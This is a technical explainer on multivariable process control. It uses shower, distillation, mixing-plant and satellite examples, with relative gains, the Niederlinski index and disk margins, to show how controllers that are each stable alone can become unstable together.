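# How Individually Safe Cooperative Agents Become Unsafe Together in Coupled Systems

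## The question and the basic ideas

Many engineered systems have several controllers acting on one process. Each controller monitors one quantity and adjusts one input, but most inputs affect more than one quantity. For example, suppose two people control a shower. One watches the flow and turns the hot tap, while the other watches the temperature and turns the cold tap. They want the same result, say 14 litres a minute at 40 °C, and either could easily control their own quantity if the other left their tap alone. But each tap changes both flow and temperature, so every adjustment by one person disturbs the quantity the other is controlling.

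The general question is whether agents that share a goal, and that each pass their own safety test, can still behave unsafely when they all act at once, and if so, how. An agent can be a person, a valve controller or a trained program. Its lever is the input it moves, such as a tap, a voltage setting or a throttle. Control engineers have had a numerical measure of the interaction between agents since 1966, and the question also arises for power grids, programs that learn as a team and software agents that manage shared computers. The agents share a goal, so competition and malice play no part. Neither person in the shower gains when the other fails, so any trouble has to come from the plumbing and from how the two people react.

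### A shower that never settles

Two equations describe the shower in Johnston (2004), in *Analyzing the Shower Process*, a set of lecture notes on process control. The total flow is the sum of the hot and cold flows, and the temperature is their weighted average:

$$F = F_h + F_c, \qquad T = \frac{F_h T_h + F_c T_c}{F_h + F_c}$$

Suppose the hot supply is at 60 °C and the cold at 20 °C. The shower runs at 12 litres a minute, half from each tap, and the two people want 14 litres a minute. They take turns, and each fully corrects the error in the quantity he or she watches.

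The flow person opens the hot tap by 2 litres a minute, which corrects the flow but heats the water to 42.9 °C. The temperature person adds 2 litres a minute of cold, which restores 40 °C but raises the flow to 16 litres a minute. The flow person then takes 2 litres a minute off the hot tap, the water drops to 37.1 °C, and the temperature person takes 2 litres a minute off the cold tap. The shower is back at its original 12 litres a minute, and the cycle repeats forever. Working alone, each person would have reached their own target in one move.

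Now only the boiler changes. The target stays at 14 litres a minute and 40 °C. The table gives the error in the flow, in litres a minute, after each round (one turn by each person).

| Hot supply | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | −2 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 60 °C | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 70 °C | −2 | +3 | −4.5 | +6.75 |

The people follow the same rule in every row. With the cooler boiler they converge, and with the hotter one their corrections make things steadily worse.

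### Loops, gain and stability

A control loop consists of a controller, the quantity it measures and the lever it moves in response. The loop is closed while the controller is reacting and open while its lever stays still. Feedback is the general term for an arrangement like this, in which the lever affects the measurement and the measurement affects the lever.

Gain is the amount by which an output changes per unit change of an input. With the 60 °C supply, the hot tap's gain on shower temperature is about 1.5 degrees for each extra litre of hot water a minute. Controllers have a gain too. In *Simulating the Shower Process* (Johnston, 2004), a controller with a gain of 1 changes its lever by 10% in response to a 10% error, and one with a gain of 2 changes it by 20%.

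A controller that responds only in proportion to the error needs some error to keep its lever away from the resting position. If the hot supply cools and stays cool, Johnston's equations therefore leave both the flow and the temperature permanently off target. A controller with integral action avoids this by continuing to move its lever until the error is zero. According to *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023), process plants of the 1920s had proportional controllers whose resting position somebody had to correct by hand, and integral action began as a way to automate that correction. The two people in the shower have integral action in effect, since each keeps turning a tap until the error is gone. This makes them accurate, but it also means that neither will accept a small error to avoid disturbing the other.

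A system is stable if "bounded disturbances give bounded errors", according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on a control textbook's companion site. The 70 °C shower fails this definition. Left alone, its taps would deliver a steady stream, so the growing swing comes entirely from the corrections. Damping describes how fast a swing dies out. The 50 °C shower has plenty of damping, because the error halves every round. The 60 °C shower has none, and at 70 °C the damping is negative, meaning the swing grows.

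A margin is the distance to instability. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability Margins* (2012) defines two. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the system becomes unstable. If the flow person acts alone, with the cold tap still, and corrects by twice the error each time, an error of −2 becomes +2, then −2 again, without end. A person who corrects by exactly the error therefore has a gain margin of two. Delay can also cause instability, because a correction that arrives half a swing late pushes the quantity further in the direction it is already going. The phase margin is the extra lag that would make the correction this late at the frequency where a swing comes back round the loop at full strength. It is expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full swing. Johnston's equations assume that the water responds at once. In a real shower, the pipe between tap and head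 adds a delay that reduces the phase margin, and people overshoot in such showers even when they are alone.

Lower gain usually makes a system more stable but slower to respond. If both people at the 70 °C boiler correct only half of their error on each turn, their swings shrink by roughly half each round.

### What makes coupling strong or weak

Coupling is the degree to which a lever changes quantities that other agents control. In the shower, where the flow person controls the hot tap and the temperature person controls the cold tap, it depends on how much of the water is hot. With the 50 °C supply, two thirds of the flow comes from the hot tap. An extra litre of hot water then warms the shower by about 0.8 degrees, while an extra litre of cold cools it by 1.5, so the flow person affects the temperature about half as strongly as the temperature person does. At 60 °C the two effects are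 equal, and at 70 °C the flow person's effect is one and a half times as strong as the temperature person's.

Those ratios, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, are the factors by which the error changes per round in the table. They match because dividing the product of the two side effects (hot tap on temperature, cold tap on flow) by the product of the two intended effects gives, ignoring sign, how much of a correction comes back to the person who made it. If one side effect is zero, the coupling is one-way and the result is zero. One agent can still disturb the other, but nothing comes back.

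The coupling also carries outside disturbances to parts of the system they would not otherwise reach. In Johnston's simulation, a change in the temperature of the hot supply alters the total flow when both controllers are on, but not when the temperature controller is off. The temperature controller passes the disturbance on to the flow as it corrects the temperature.

It also matters who moves which lever. At 70 °C the two people could swap taps, so that the flow person turns the cold one. The factor then becomes 1 divided by 1.5, and the swings die out. Johnston's rule is that the larger stream should control the flow. When hot and cold are about equal, though, the two loops interact strongly under either assignment. Different levers can work better. Johnston suggests one valve for the total flow and a second device that sets the ratio of hot to cold, much like a modern shower with a single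 temperature handle. Coupling depends on the levers and the operating conditions, so a designer cannot find it by inspecting one agent.

This problem is not serious for most loops in most plants. In *Interaction*, a chapter of their textbook on industrial controllers, Åström and Hägglund note that a plant may have thousands of loops and that engineers can often treat them one by one because the interaction is negligible. Their typical exception is blending several streams into one mixture, as the shower does. They also list boilers, paper machines, distillation towers and air-conditioning systems.

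### Why plants have many controllers

A single controller that sees every measurement and sets every lever could avoid the difficulty. Grosdidier (1986), in *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*, calls this the ideal but explains why the chemical industry mostly avoided it. Separate controllers need fewer communication links and have fewer settings to tune. Plant conditions drift, so controllers need frequent retuning, which is easier when an engineer can adjust one without touching the rest. Hardware also fails regularly, and with separate loops, operators can take a faulty one out of service and run its lever by hand while the others keep working, provided the remaining system is stable.

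A central controller also needs a good model of the whole plant, including every side effect of every lever, and someone has to build and maintain that model. Separate controllers can work with much less information.

Computers have since become cheap, and central control is now common. Skogestad describes two main approaches in today's process industry: systems built from simple, separate elements, and model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly optimises the levers using a model of the process. Skogestad argues that the simple elements are still powerful and that industry should not regard them as outdated, but concedes that they are hard to use on strongly interacping processes, where it is unclear which lever should control which quantity. A model-based method may be the better choice there. So the practical case for separate agents is weakest in the systems where their interaction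 is most dangerous. Grosdidier also wrote that loops that are stable individually can be unstable together.

### What "separately trained" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different histories, and the risks differ.

An engineer may tune an agent while no other agent is running on the plant. For example, the engineer may tune the flow controller while the cold tap stays still, so its settings are chosen without any reaction from another agent. In practice, engineers often tune loops in sequence and leave the earlier ones running, so each controller is tuned alongside only those tuned before it.

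Agents may also train in different teams and then work together. Suppose two pairs of people practise in two showers and then exchange partners. Each person has learned to work with only one partner. Someone whose old partner reacted slowly may have learned to make large corrections, which work badly with a partner who reacts quickly.

Finally, agents may train at the same time on the same system without coordinating their updates. Suppose both people learn in the same shower, and each changes habits after every session without knowing what the other is about to change. With the 60 °C supply and both people correcting 70% of their error on each turn, either one alone could go up to 120% and the shower would still settle. If both make that change after the same session, the shower won't settle, even though each update was sound given what the other person had been doing until then.

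### What "individually safe" can mean

The word "safe" needs the same care, because an agent can pass a safety test under quite different conditions.

In the simplest test, the agent works alone with the others switched off. The cold tap stays fixed and the examiner watches the flow person. This person passes at 50, 60 and 70 °C because one turn of the hot tap always corrects the flow.

A more demanding test leaves the other agents on and fixes their rules of behaviour, though their levers still move. The temperature person keeps correcting in the usual way while the examiner varies how strongly the flow person reacts. This test detects interaction, but only around one setting of the other agents, and either of the two changes to 120% would have passed it.

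The third test runs the agent with its training partners. It shows that this team works but gives no direct evidence about the same agent in another team.

Passing a harder one of these tests does not imply passing the easier ones. Åström and Hägglund describe a process with two levers where two aggressive controllers respond quickly and well together, but the system becomes unstable if either loop is broken. Those controllers would pass when tested with their partners and fail when tested alone, the reverse of the 70 °C shower. Calling an agent individually safe without naming the test therefore leaves out most of the information.

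### Instability and broken limits

Agents are jointly unsafe if they break a safety limit when they all act at once. Joint unsafety and instability can each occur without the other.

Suppose the shower water must not exceed 45 °C. With the 50 °C boiler, the two people always settle. But if they start at 6 litres a minute and want 14, the flow person's first turn of the hot tap heats the water to 45.7 °C. The system is stable, but it exceeds the limit before the temperature person can respond.

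With the 70 °C boiler, the pair is unstable. But if they ask for only a tenth of a litre more than the 12 they have, the early swings are tiny, and the water first passes 45 °C on the flow person's ninth turn. If one of them lets go of the tap before then, nobody gets hurt. Real valves also have end stops, which can stop the swings from growing, sometimes while they are still within the limits.

The system can also exceed a limit without any swing. Fourteen litres a minute at 40 °C may be exactly what both people want, but it may still empty the hot tank, which neither is watching.

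## How one controller can reverse the effect of another's lever

The factor that multiplies the shower's error each round is negative because hot and cold water push the temperature in opposite directions, so the error changes sign every round. If the factor is positive, the error keeps the same sign, and if the factor is also greater than one, the quantities move further and further in one direction instead of swinging back and forth. Gentler corrections reduce the swings in the shower, but they cannot stop this kind of runaway.

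Åström and Hägglund give a small plant with this property in *Interaction*. It has two levers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and two measured quantities, $y_1$ and $y_2$, all expressed as departures from their normal values. Once everything has settled,

$$y_1 = u_1 + 2u_2, \qquad y_2 = u_1 + u_2$$

Controller 1 uses lever 1 to keep $y_1$ on target, and controller 2 uses lever 2 to keep $y_2$ on target. While lever 2 stays still, raising lever 1 by one unit raises both $y_1$ and $y_2$ by one unit. When controller 2 is switched on, with integral action, it cancels the change in $y_2$ by lowering lever 2 by one unit. That lowers $y_1$ by two units, so $y_1$ ends one unit below where it started. Controller 1 still lowers lever 1 whenever $y_1$ is too high, but this now pushes $y_1$ higher.

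The reversal depends on how hard controller 2 pushes. If it responds only in proportion to its error, with gain $k_2$, the lasting effect of lever 1 on $y_1$ is

$$\frac{1-k_2}{1+k_2}$$

This is 1 when controller 2 is off, 0.33 at $k_2 = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $k_2 = 0.8$. It reaches zero at $k_2 = 1$ and is negative beyond that. (The book describes the pair as unstable at 0.8 when controller 1 has integral action. This appears to be a slip, since the formula gives a limit of 1.) In the long run, integral action in controller 2 has the same effect as an unlimited $k_2$, so controller 2 eventually completes the reversal, however slowly it works.

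### The relative gain

In 1966 E. H. Bristol proposed a number that shows such a reversal in advance. Write $g_{ij}$ for the settled gain of lever $j$ on quantity $i$:

$$y_1 = g_{11}u_1 + g_{12}u_2, \qquad y_2 = g_{21}u_1 + g_{22}u_2$$

With loop 2 open, the gain of lever 1 on $y_1$ is $g_{11}$. With loop 2 closed and holding $y_2$ at zero, the second equation gives $u_2 = -(g_{21}/g_{22})\,u_1$. Putting this into the first equation changes the gain to $g_{11} - g_{12}g_{21}/g_{22}$. The relative gain is the open-loop gain divided by the closed-loop one:

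$$\lambda = \frac{g_{11}}{g_{11} - g_{12}g_{21}/g_{22}} = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{g_{12}g_{21}}{g_{11}g_{22}}}$$

The fraction in the last denominator is the shower's factor with its sign restored. In the example plant the fraction is 2, so $\lambda = -1$. For the 50, 60 and 70 °C showers it is −0.5, −1 and −1.5, which gives relative gains of 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4. These relative gains equal the shares of hot water in the flow.

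A relative gain of 1 means that lever 1 has the same lasting effect whether the other loop is open or closed. The relative gain is also 1 with one-way coupling, where one loop can still disturb the other. *Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) gives an example of a plant in which lever 2 has no effect on $y_1$, but lever 1 moves $y_2$ five times as strongly as it moves $y_1$. Two loops that are stable individually remain stable together in this plant. But if they are equally fast, a swinging target for $y_1$ can push $y_2$ off target by up to 2.5 times the size of the swing. To keep that error smaller than the swing, the engineer has to make the first loop about five times slower than the second.

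When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, closing the other loop amplifies the lever's effect. In another plant from the same book, $\lambda$ is 0.17, so closing the second loop multiplies the first lever's effect by about six. A controller tuned alone then reacts about six times too strongly. With one loop five times slower than the other, the two loops were stable together but oscillated badly. The oscillations disappeared only when one loop was about 22 times slower.

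When the relative gain is above 1, the loops work against each other and the lever loses strength. The book's model of a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling, has a relative gain of 35, so each lever keeps less than 3% of its effect once the other loop is closed. Such a plant is very sensitive to errors in its model. Changing a single gain by a fraction $1/\lambda$, here just under 3%, can reduce the remaining effect to zero, and any larger change in that direction makes the relative gain negative. Skogestad and Postlethwaite caution that the four gains in a real column may be physically linked, so one cannot change alone. Inaccurate valves are a more common problem, and they do the most harm to controllers that try to cancel the coupling by calculation.

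When the value is below 0, the lever's effect reverses. With two loops, this happens when the product of the side effects has the same sign as the product of the intended effects and is larger in magnitude.

### Choosing which lever controls which quantity

With more levers there is one relative gain for each combination of a quantity and a lever. It compares the lever's gain when every other loop is open with its gain when the other loops hold all the other quantities constant. If $G$ is the table of settled gains and $G^{-1}$ its matrix inverse, then

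$$\lambda_{ij} = g_{ij}\,\big(G^{-1}\big)_{ji}$$

Together these numbers form the relative gain array. Every row and every column adds up to 1, and changing the units of a lever or a quantity leaves the array as it was. For the example plant,

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Engineers use the array mainly for pairing, or deciding which lever will control which quantity. Bristol advised choosing pairings with relative gains as close to 1 as possible and avoiding negative ones. In the example, this means swapping the levers so that lever 2 controls $y_1$ and lever 1 controls $y_2$, both with a relative gain of 2. Skogestad and Postlethwaite apply the rule to a soft drink made of one fifth sugar and four fifths water. The relative gain is 0.2 if sugar controls the total amount and 0.8 if water does, which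 agrees with Johnston's rule for the shower.

In larger plants the array can rule out most of the options quickly. The book gives one for a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and the signs of its entries are enough to settle the pairing:

| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity 1 | positive | positive | negative |
| Quantity 2 | negative | positive | positive |
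| Quantity 3 | negative | negative | positive |

The third quantity has a positive value only with lever 3. That leaves lever 2 for the second quantity and lever 1 for the first, so five of the six possible pairings are ruled out. In some plants, all six are. For example, another array in the book has two quantities whose only positive value is with the same lever, so one of them must be paired with a lever for which its value is negative. This cannot happen with two levers if every lever affects every quantity, because the two numbers in a row add up to 1 and at least one must be positive.

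A bad pairing can still appear to work. Skogestad and Postlethwaite imagine that they have offices in different countries, one in Britain and one in Norway, and that each adjusts the heating in his own office using a thermometer in the other's. Neither heater affects the temperature its controller measures, so both relative gains are zero. But each man's adjustment changes the other's reading, and the other's response eventually changes his own reading. After some trial and error, they found controller settings that held both simulated temperatures on target, though poorly. One controller had to respond in the opposite direction to the other. A system that behaves acceptably with every controller running is therefore only weak evidence that each agent has a sensible lever.

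### Two controllers that are stable alone at every setting

The settled gains describe where the example plant ends up, but not how it gets there. In *Interaction*, each lever acts on each quantity through two delays in succession, each smoothing the response over about one unit of time. In control theory notation, these delays multiply every gain by $1/(s+1)^2$. Here $s$ is the rate in an error that changes over time as $e^{st}$. Solving for $s$ gives the rates at which errors can grow or die out, and a positive solution means growth.

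Give both loops the controller $k(1 + 1/s)$, which combines a proportional response with integral action. A larger $k$ makes it react faster. If either loop runs alone, its errors satisfy

$$1 + k\,\frac{s+1}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{(s+1)^2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s^2 + s + k = 0$$

Both solutions have a negative real part for every positive $k$, so the loop is stable whether its tuning is aggressive or cautious. Its gain margin is unlimited, and either agent would get the best possible mark if tested alone.

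With both loops closed, write $a = s(s+1)$. The two loops' equations are now linked through the side effects of 2 and 1:

$$(a+k)^2 - 2k^2 = a^2 + 2ka - k^2 = 0$$

One solution is $a = (\sqrt{2}-1)k \approx 0.414k$. Since $a = s^2 + s$, this gives

$$s = \frac{-1 + \sqrt{1 + 1.657k}}{2}$$

which is positive for every positive $k$.

| $k$ | Either loop alone | Growth rate with both closed | Time for the error to double |
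|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stable | 0.315 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | stable | 0.040 | 17 |
| 0.01 | stable | 0.004 | 168 |

Slower tuning delays the failure but does not prevent it. This could make the problem harder to find, because a test lasting ten time units would show an obvious runaway in the first row and very little in the third. Tuning one controller much faster than the other doesn't prevent it either. With separate settings $k_1$ and $k_2$, the last term becomes $-k_1k_2$, which is negative whenever both settings are positive, so a growing solution remains.

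Suppose $y_1$ is 1 unit too high and $y_2$ is 0.7 too low. Controller 1 lowers its lever by 1 and controller 2 raises its lever by 0.7. Each move would correct that controller's error if the other did nothing. Together, the moves change $y_1$ by −1 + 1.4 = +0.4 and $y_2$ by −1 + 0.7 = −0.3. Both errors have grown, so both controllers push further in the same directions. The levers keep moving apart until one reaches its end stop or something breaks.

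Exchanging the levers cures this. Lever 2 now controls $y_1$ with a gain of 2, lever 1 controls $y_2$ with a gain of 1, and the same two controllers give

$$(a+2k)(a+k) - k^2 = a^2 + 3ka + k^2 = 0$$

The solutions are $a = -0.382k$ and $a = -2.618k$, so the errors die out for every positive $k$. The controllers, their settings and their shared goal are unchanged, so the assignment of levers caused the failure.

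### A test that needs only the settled gains

The calculation above required the plant's full dynamics, which engineers often lack. A. Niederlinski proposed a condition in 1971 that needs only the settled gains. His index is the determinant of the gain table divided by the product of the gains that the loops actually use:

$$N = \frac{\det G}{g_{11}\,g_{22}\cdots g_{nn}}$$

For two loops the determinant is $g_{11}g_{22} - g_{12}g_{21}$, and the index equals $1/\lambda$, as Hovd and Skogestad (1994) note in *Pairing Criteria for Decentralized Control of Unstable Plants*. In the example the index is −1, and swapping the levers changes it to 0.5.

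Grosdidier found an error in Niederlinski's published theorem and corrected it. The corrected version assumes that the plant is stable without control, that every controller has integral action, and that each loop is stable when it runs alone. The plant and controllers, excluding the integrators, must also be "proper", meaning that their combined response does not grow without limit as signal frequency increases. If these assumptions hold and the index is negative, the loops are unstable together at every positive gain. Niederlinski had left out the properness requirement. Without it, the result can fail even for a single loop, as Grosdidier shows with a controller that pushes in the wrong direction at steady state but is stable when its gain is high enough.

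The proof works by checking the sign of one number. Written out in powers of $s$, the equation for the example plant is

$$s^4 + 2s^3 + (1+2k)s^2 + 2ks - k^2 = 0$$

The left side is negative at $s = 0$, where it equals $-k^2$, and positive for large $s$, so it must cross zero at some positive $s$. That root corresponds to a growing error. In the general case, the last term has the same sign as the index, and changing the controllers' speed never changes that sign.

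Niederlinski also claimed the converse, that a positive index rules out this kind of instability. Grosdidier shows that this holds only for systems with at most two loops. Even then, a positive index guarantees only that some stable setting exists. For example, the swings in the 70 °C shower grew even though its index is 2.5.

### What happens when a loop is switched off

An engineer could easily fix the runaway pair in another way by accident. Suppose the engineer tunes controller 1 first, with $k_1 = 1$, and leaves it running while tuning controller 2. Because controller 1 is compensating, lever 2 now has the opposite effect on $y_2$, so the engineer reverses controller 2's response, with $k_2 = -0.1$. The equation becomes $a^2 + 0.9a + 0.1 = 0$, and every error dies out with both controllers running.

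Then valve 1 reaches its end stop, so controller 1 can no longer compensate. Lever 2 regains its original effect, so controller 2 now pushes the wrong way, and controller 2's error doubles about every eight time units. The whole system was stable only while controller 1 stayed in service, and no test with both controllers running would have revealed this.

Grosdidier proves that when a controller uses a lever whose relative gain is negative, at least one of three things is true: the whole system is unstable, that controller's loop is unstable on its own, or the rest of the system becomes unstable when that loop is switched off. This holds if the plant is stable without control and both the controller and the rest of the control system have integral action. The rest of the control system can otherwise be of any design, even a single central controller.

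The argument starts from another way of writing the relative gain of loop $j$:

$$\lambda_{jj} = \frac{g_{jj}\,\det G^{jj}}{\det G}$$

Here $G^{jj}$ is the gain table without quantity $j$ and lever $j$. Including the controllers' own gains leaves the ratio unchanged. If the ratio is negative, one or all three of its terms are negative, and each negative term guarantees one of the three instabilities. The negative term is the determinant of the whole system in the original example, where each controller pushes the right way on its own, and the term for controller 2 alone in the retuned pair.

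Loops stop working often enough for this to matter. Grosdidier lists burned-out thermocouples, stuck valves and heaters at maximum power. A loop whose lever is at its limit is effectively open, even if nobody has switched it off. Skogestad and Postlethwaite therefore advise against using a lever with a negative relative gain. If there is no alternative, they advise ensuring that the loops stay in service.

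Two loops are an unusually favourable case. Grosdidier shows that if their relative gain is positive, cautiously tuned separate controllers can be stable together and remain stable when either one fails. Most multivariable control problems in the process industries involved only two loops, and Grosdidier suggested that this and the stability result might together explain why those industries had rarely needed anything more elaborate.

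### Where the tests stop working

The relative gain and the index are normally calculated from settled gains, but a plant's coupling can change with the speed of the disturbance. Skogestad and Postlethwaite model a pressurised vessel that separates oil and gas. The obvious pairing uses the liquid valve to control the liquid level and the gas valve to control the pressure. Its relative gain is 1 both at steady state and for very fast changes, but drops to about 0.25 for changes lasting around ten minutes, where the opposite pairing looks better. The opposite pairing works best when the delay in the controls is five seconds or more, and the obvious one works best when the delay is one second. Skogestad and Postlethwaite therefore recommend calculating the array across a range of speeds, especially around the speed at which the loops will operate.

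The gains also come from a linear model, in which twice the movement has twice the effect. Svensen, Hørsholt and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning*, checked this for a simulated cement plant by moving each lever up and down by 0.5% and 1%. Nearly all the responses scaled as expected, but the effect of one fuel flow on the oxygen level at the kiln inlet changed sign with the size of the step, even in this small range. A relative gain calculated from that response could have the wrong sign. Large relative gains do not always prevent control, since two of the hand-chosen loops had relative gains of 13 and 19 and the simulated plant still settled. But this was an easy test, because the simulated valves responded exactly as commanded and plants with large relative gains are sensitive to errors in how valves respond.

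The sign rules assume a plant that is stable without control, and they can reverse when it isn't. Hovd and Skogestad studied a model of a chemical reactor that releases heat and drifts away from its operating point if left alone. Under the usual rule, they would have chosen the only pairing with positive relative gains, but that pairing could not be stable under every failure. They instead chose the pairing whose three relative gains were all negative, which was stable in all seven combinations with at least one loop running. However, it was extremely slow, taking around a week to respond in the worst direction. They thought many designers would choose the conventional pairing for its better performance and accept the risk of instability when a loop failed.

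With more than two loops, even a stable plant can pass one test and fail the other. Grosdidier gives a system of three loops that are each stable alone and have an index of 2.5, yet are unstable together at every common gain. Their relative gains are −0.5, −2.2 and −0.8, so the array detects the problem. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the opposite case, a four-loop plant whose four relative gains are all positive but whose index is −19.

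### A perfect array with unstable loops

A four-by-four plant in the same book passes both tests and can still be unstable:

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & \alpha & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each quantity is paired with the lever of the same number. For any nonzero $\alpha$, the relative gains of all four pairings are exactly 1, every other entry in the array is 0, and the index is also 1, so the plant appears to have no two-way coupling. The example builds on one that Johnson and Shapiro published in 1986. In the first edition of their book, Skogestad and Postlethwaite wrongly wrote that such an array proves that coupling runs in only one direction. The first printing of the second edition limited the claim to three loops or fewer, but it holds only for two.

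A web note, *Counterexample to "RGA=I implies that the plant is one-way coupled"*, describes a mixing process with these gains. Streams 1 and 2 combine into the first mixture. Loop 2 controls the second mixture by adjusting stream 2, but stream 2 affects that mixture only through a side stream kept at a tenth of its flow ($\alpha = 0.1$). To change the second mixture by one litre, loop 2 must change stream 2 by ten, and all ten litres also enter the first and third mixtures. Loop 3 is limited in the same way by its own side stream, and its excess flow enters the second and fourth mixtures.

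Suppose all four loops have pure integral controllers, tuned so that each one alone removes its error smoothly and at the same speed. With $\alpha = 0.1$, some errors grow nearly eight times as fast as a single loop would remove them. The instability begins when $\alpha$ falls below 0.5. The book gives this threshold as 0.4 and the web note as about 0.1, but both values lie inside the unstable range. If all four loops are slowed equally, the errors still grow, but more slowly, as they did with two levers.

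The array does not detect this problem because it compares each lever's gain in only two situations, when the other loops are off and when they have finished correcting. The gain is the same in both. The problem arises while all four loops are still correcting.

The index misses it for a different reason. A gain table multiplies some patterns of lever movement by a single number, called an eigenvalue. The movements of 1 and −0.7 in the two-lever plant are such a pattern, with an eigenvalue of about −0.4, and the minus sign makes the errors grow. The determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, so one negative eigenvalue makes it negative, but a second makes it positive again. With the controllers' settings included, the mixing process has eigenvalues of about 11.9, 0.08, −0.13 and −7.9. Two of these are negative, so errors grow in two patterns while the index stays positive.

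Grosdidier gives a stronger test based on the eigenvalues. If all of them have positive real parts, the loops are stable together whenever their common gain is low enough, but if any has a negative real part, no range of low gains makes them stable. The mixing process fails this test. Guaranteeing stability at higher gains requires a stricter tool, such as Grosdidier's µ interaction measure, which limits how strongly each loop may respond.

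But the eigenvalues also depend on the relative settings of all the controllers. The mixing process can be stable if its loops run at very different speeds, with loop 1 fastest and loop 4 slowest, because each slower lever's effect then keeps its original direction once the faster loops have settled. The plant's gains alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a particular set of controllers is stable, and testing a single controller provides even less information.

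## Why testing one agent at a time overstates the safety margin

According to documentation from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, engineers often compute gain and phase margins for one loop at a time while the other loops stay closed. Two controllers can get perfect results in this test even when a small error would make the system unstable.

### A satellite with two excellent controllers

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, take their example from a 1978 paper by the control theorist J. Doyle. A satellite spins about one axis, and two controllers have to remove any rotation about the other two axes, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Because of the spin, rotation about one of these axes keeps turning into rotation about the other. In the version in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, the rotations change at the rates

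$$\dot{x}_1 = 10x_2 + u_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -10x_1 + u_2$$

and the controllers measure

$$y_1 = x_1 + 10x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2 - 10x_1$$

Without control, the satellite would wobble forever. Each controller has a gain of 1, so the two controllers set their levers to $u_1 = -y_1$ and $u_2 = -y_2$. Substituting these gives $\dot{x}_1 = -x_1$ and $\dot{x}_2 = -x_2$. Each controller exactly cancels the coupling into its own axis, and both rotations die out.

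When we test controller 1 while controller 2 stays at its design gain, $x_2$ decays to zero whatever lever 1 does. That leaves $\dot{x}_1 = u_1$ and $y_1 = x_1$, so the lever's effect accumulates over time, a response control engineers write as $1/s$. If controller 1 has gain $k$, the rotation shrinks at rate $k$, so every positive gain is stable and the gain margin is unlimited.

The phase margin is 90 degrees. An accumulating response already lags its input by a quarter of a cycle, so a further lag of a quarter cycle would make corrections arrive half a cycle late. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), a workshop lecture, gives this margin as a delay of about 1.6 seconds. The results for controller 2 are the same. The only gain failure this test can find is a lever that stops responding altogether, which leaves a rotation that never dies out.

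### Two small errors at once

Real actuators don't deliver exactly what a controller asks for. Suppose lever 1 moves by $1+e_1$ times the requested amount and lever 2 by $1+e_2$ times. The cancellation is then incomplete:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -(1+e_1)x_1 - 10e_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 10e_2x_1 - (1+e_2)x_2$$

The growth rates $s$ of these equations satisfy

$$(s+1+e_1)(s+1+e_2) + 100e_1e_2 = 0$$

or, multiplied out,

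$$s^2 + (2+e_1+e_2)\,s + (1+e_1+e_2+101e_1e_2) = 0$$

The satellite is stable only if the coefficient of $s$ and the constant term are both positive. If $e_2 = 0$, the constant term is $1+e_1$, which is positive as long as lever 1 responds in the right direction, however weakly. But if the errors are equal and opposite, $e_1 = e$ and $e_2 = -e$, the constant term is $1 - 101e^2$, which is negative when $e$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{101}$, or just under 10%.

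| Gain of lever 1 | Gain of lever 2 | Constant term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | stable |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | stable |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | stable |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.21 | stable |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.01 | error doubles every 139 seconds |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | −3.04 | error doubles every 0.7 seconds |

One lever can therefore be ten times too strong without harm, but if two levers are off by 10% in opposite directions, the system runs away slowly, and at 20% it runs away fast. According to *Multivariable Feedback Control*, 20% is a typical error in process control.

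The one-at-a-time margins don't depend on the strength of the coupling. If the coupling is $a$ instead of 10, each loop still looks like $1/s$. But the joint limit is $1/\sqrt{a^2+1}$, which falls from 71% for a coupling of 1 to 1% for a coupling of 100.

### The direction that the test leaves out

The dangerous part of the constant term is $101e_1e_2$, which is zero whenever either gain is exact. An error in lever 1 lets rotation leak from $x_2$ into $x_1$. If lever 2 is exact, nothing leaks back and the disturbance dies out. If both levers have errors, the disturbance leaks back into $x_2$, and when the errors have opposite signs, it returns with its original sign and reinforces itself.

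NASA presents this as a map with the gain of lever 1 on one axis and the gain of lever 2 on the other. The design is at (1, 1). Testing one controller at a time covers only the horizontal and vertical lines through that point, and both lines are stable for every positive gain. The unstable regions are between the lines, where one gain is too high and the other too low. The nearest unstable point differs from the design by about 0.1 in each gain.

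Raising or lowering both gains together would also miss these regions, because with $e_1 = e_2 = e$ the constant term is $1 + 2e + 101e^2$, which is always positive. An engineer who tested each controller separately and then scaled both gains together would find no problem.

Trying every combination of gains is easy with two levers, but ten levers with only three settings each (low, normal and high) have 59,049 combinations, and the worst error may lie between those settings. Measurement errors add more combinations. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* puts the satellite's joint limit at only about 5% when its two sensors can have errors as well as its two levers.

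The satellite is an extreme case, and the loss is usually smaller. In an aircraft example from the same paper, the controller remains stable when one gain, at the input to the aircraft, is multiplied by any factor from 0.44 to 2.26. If the model's vertical force and pitching moment can also be wrong, and all three errors are independent, the range for each shrinks to 0.65 to 1.54, which is a substantial loss but still leaves a useful margin.

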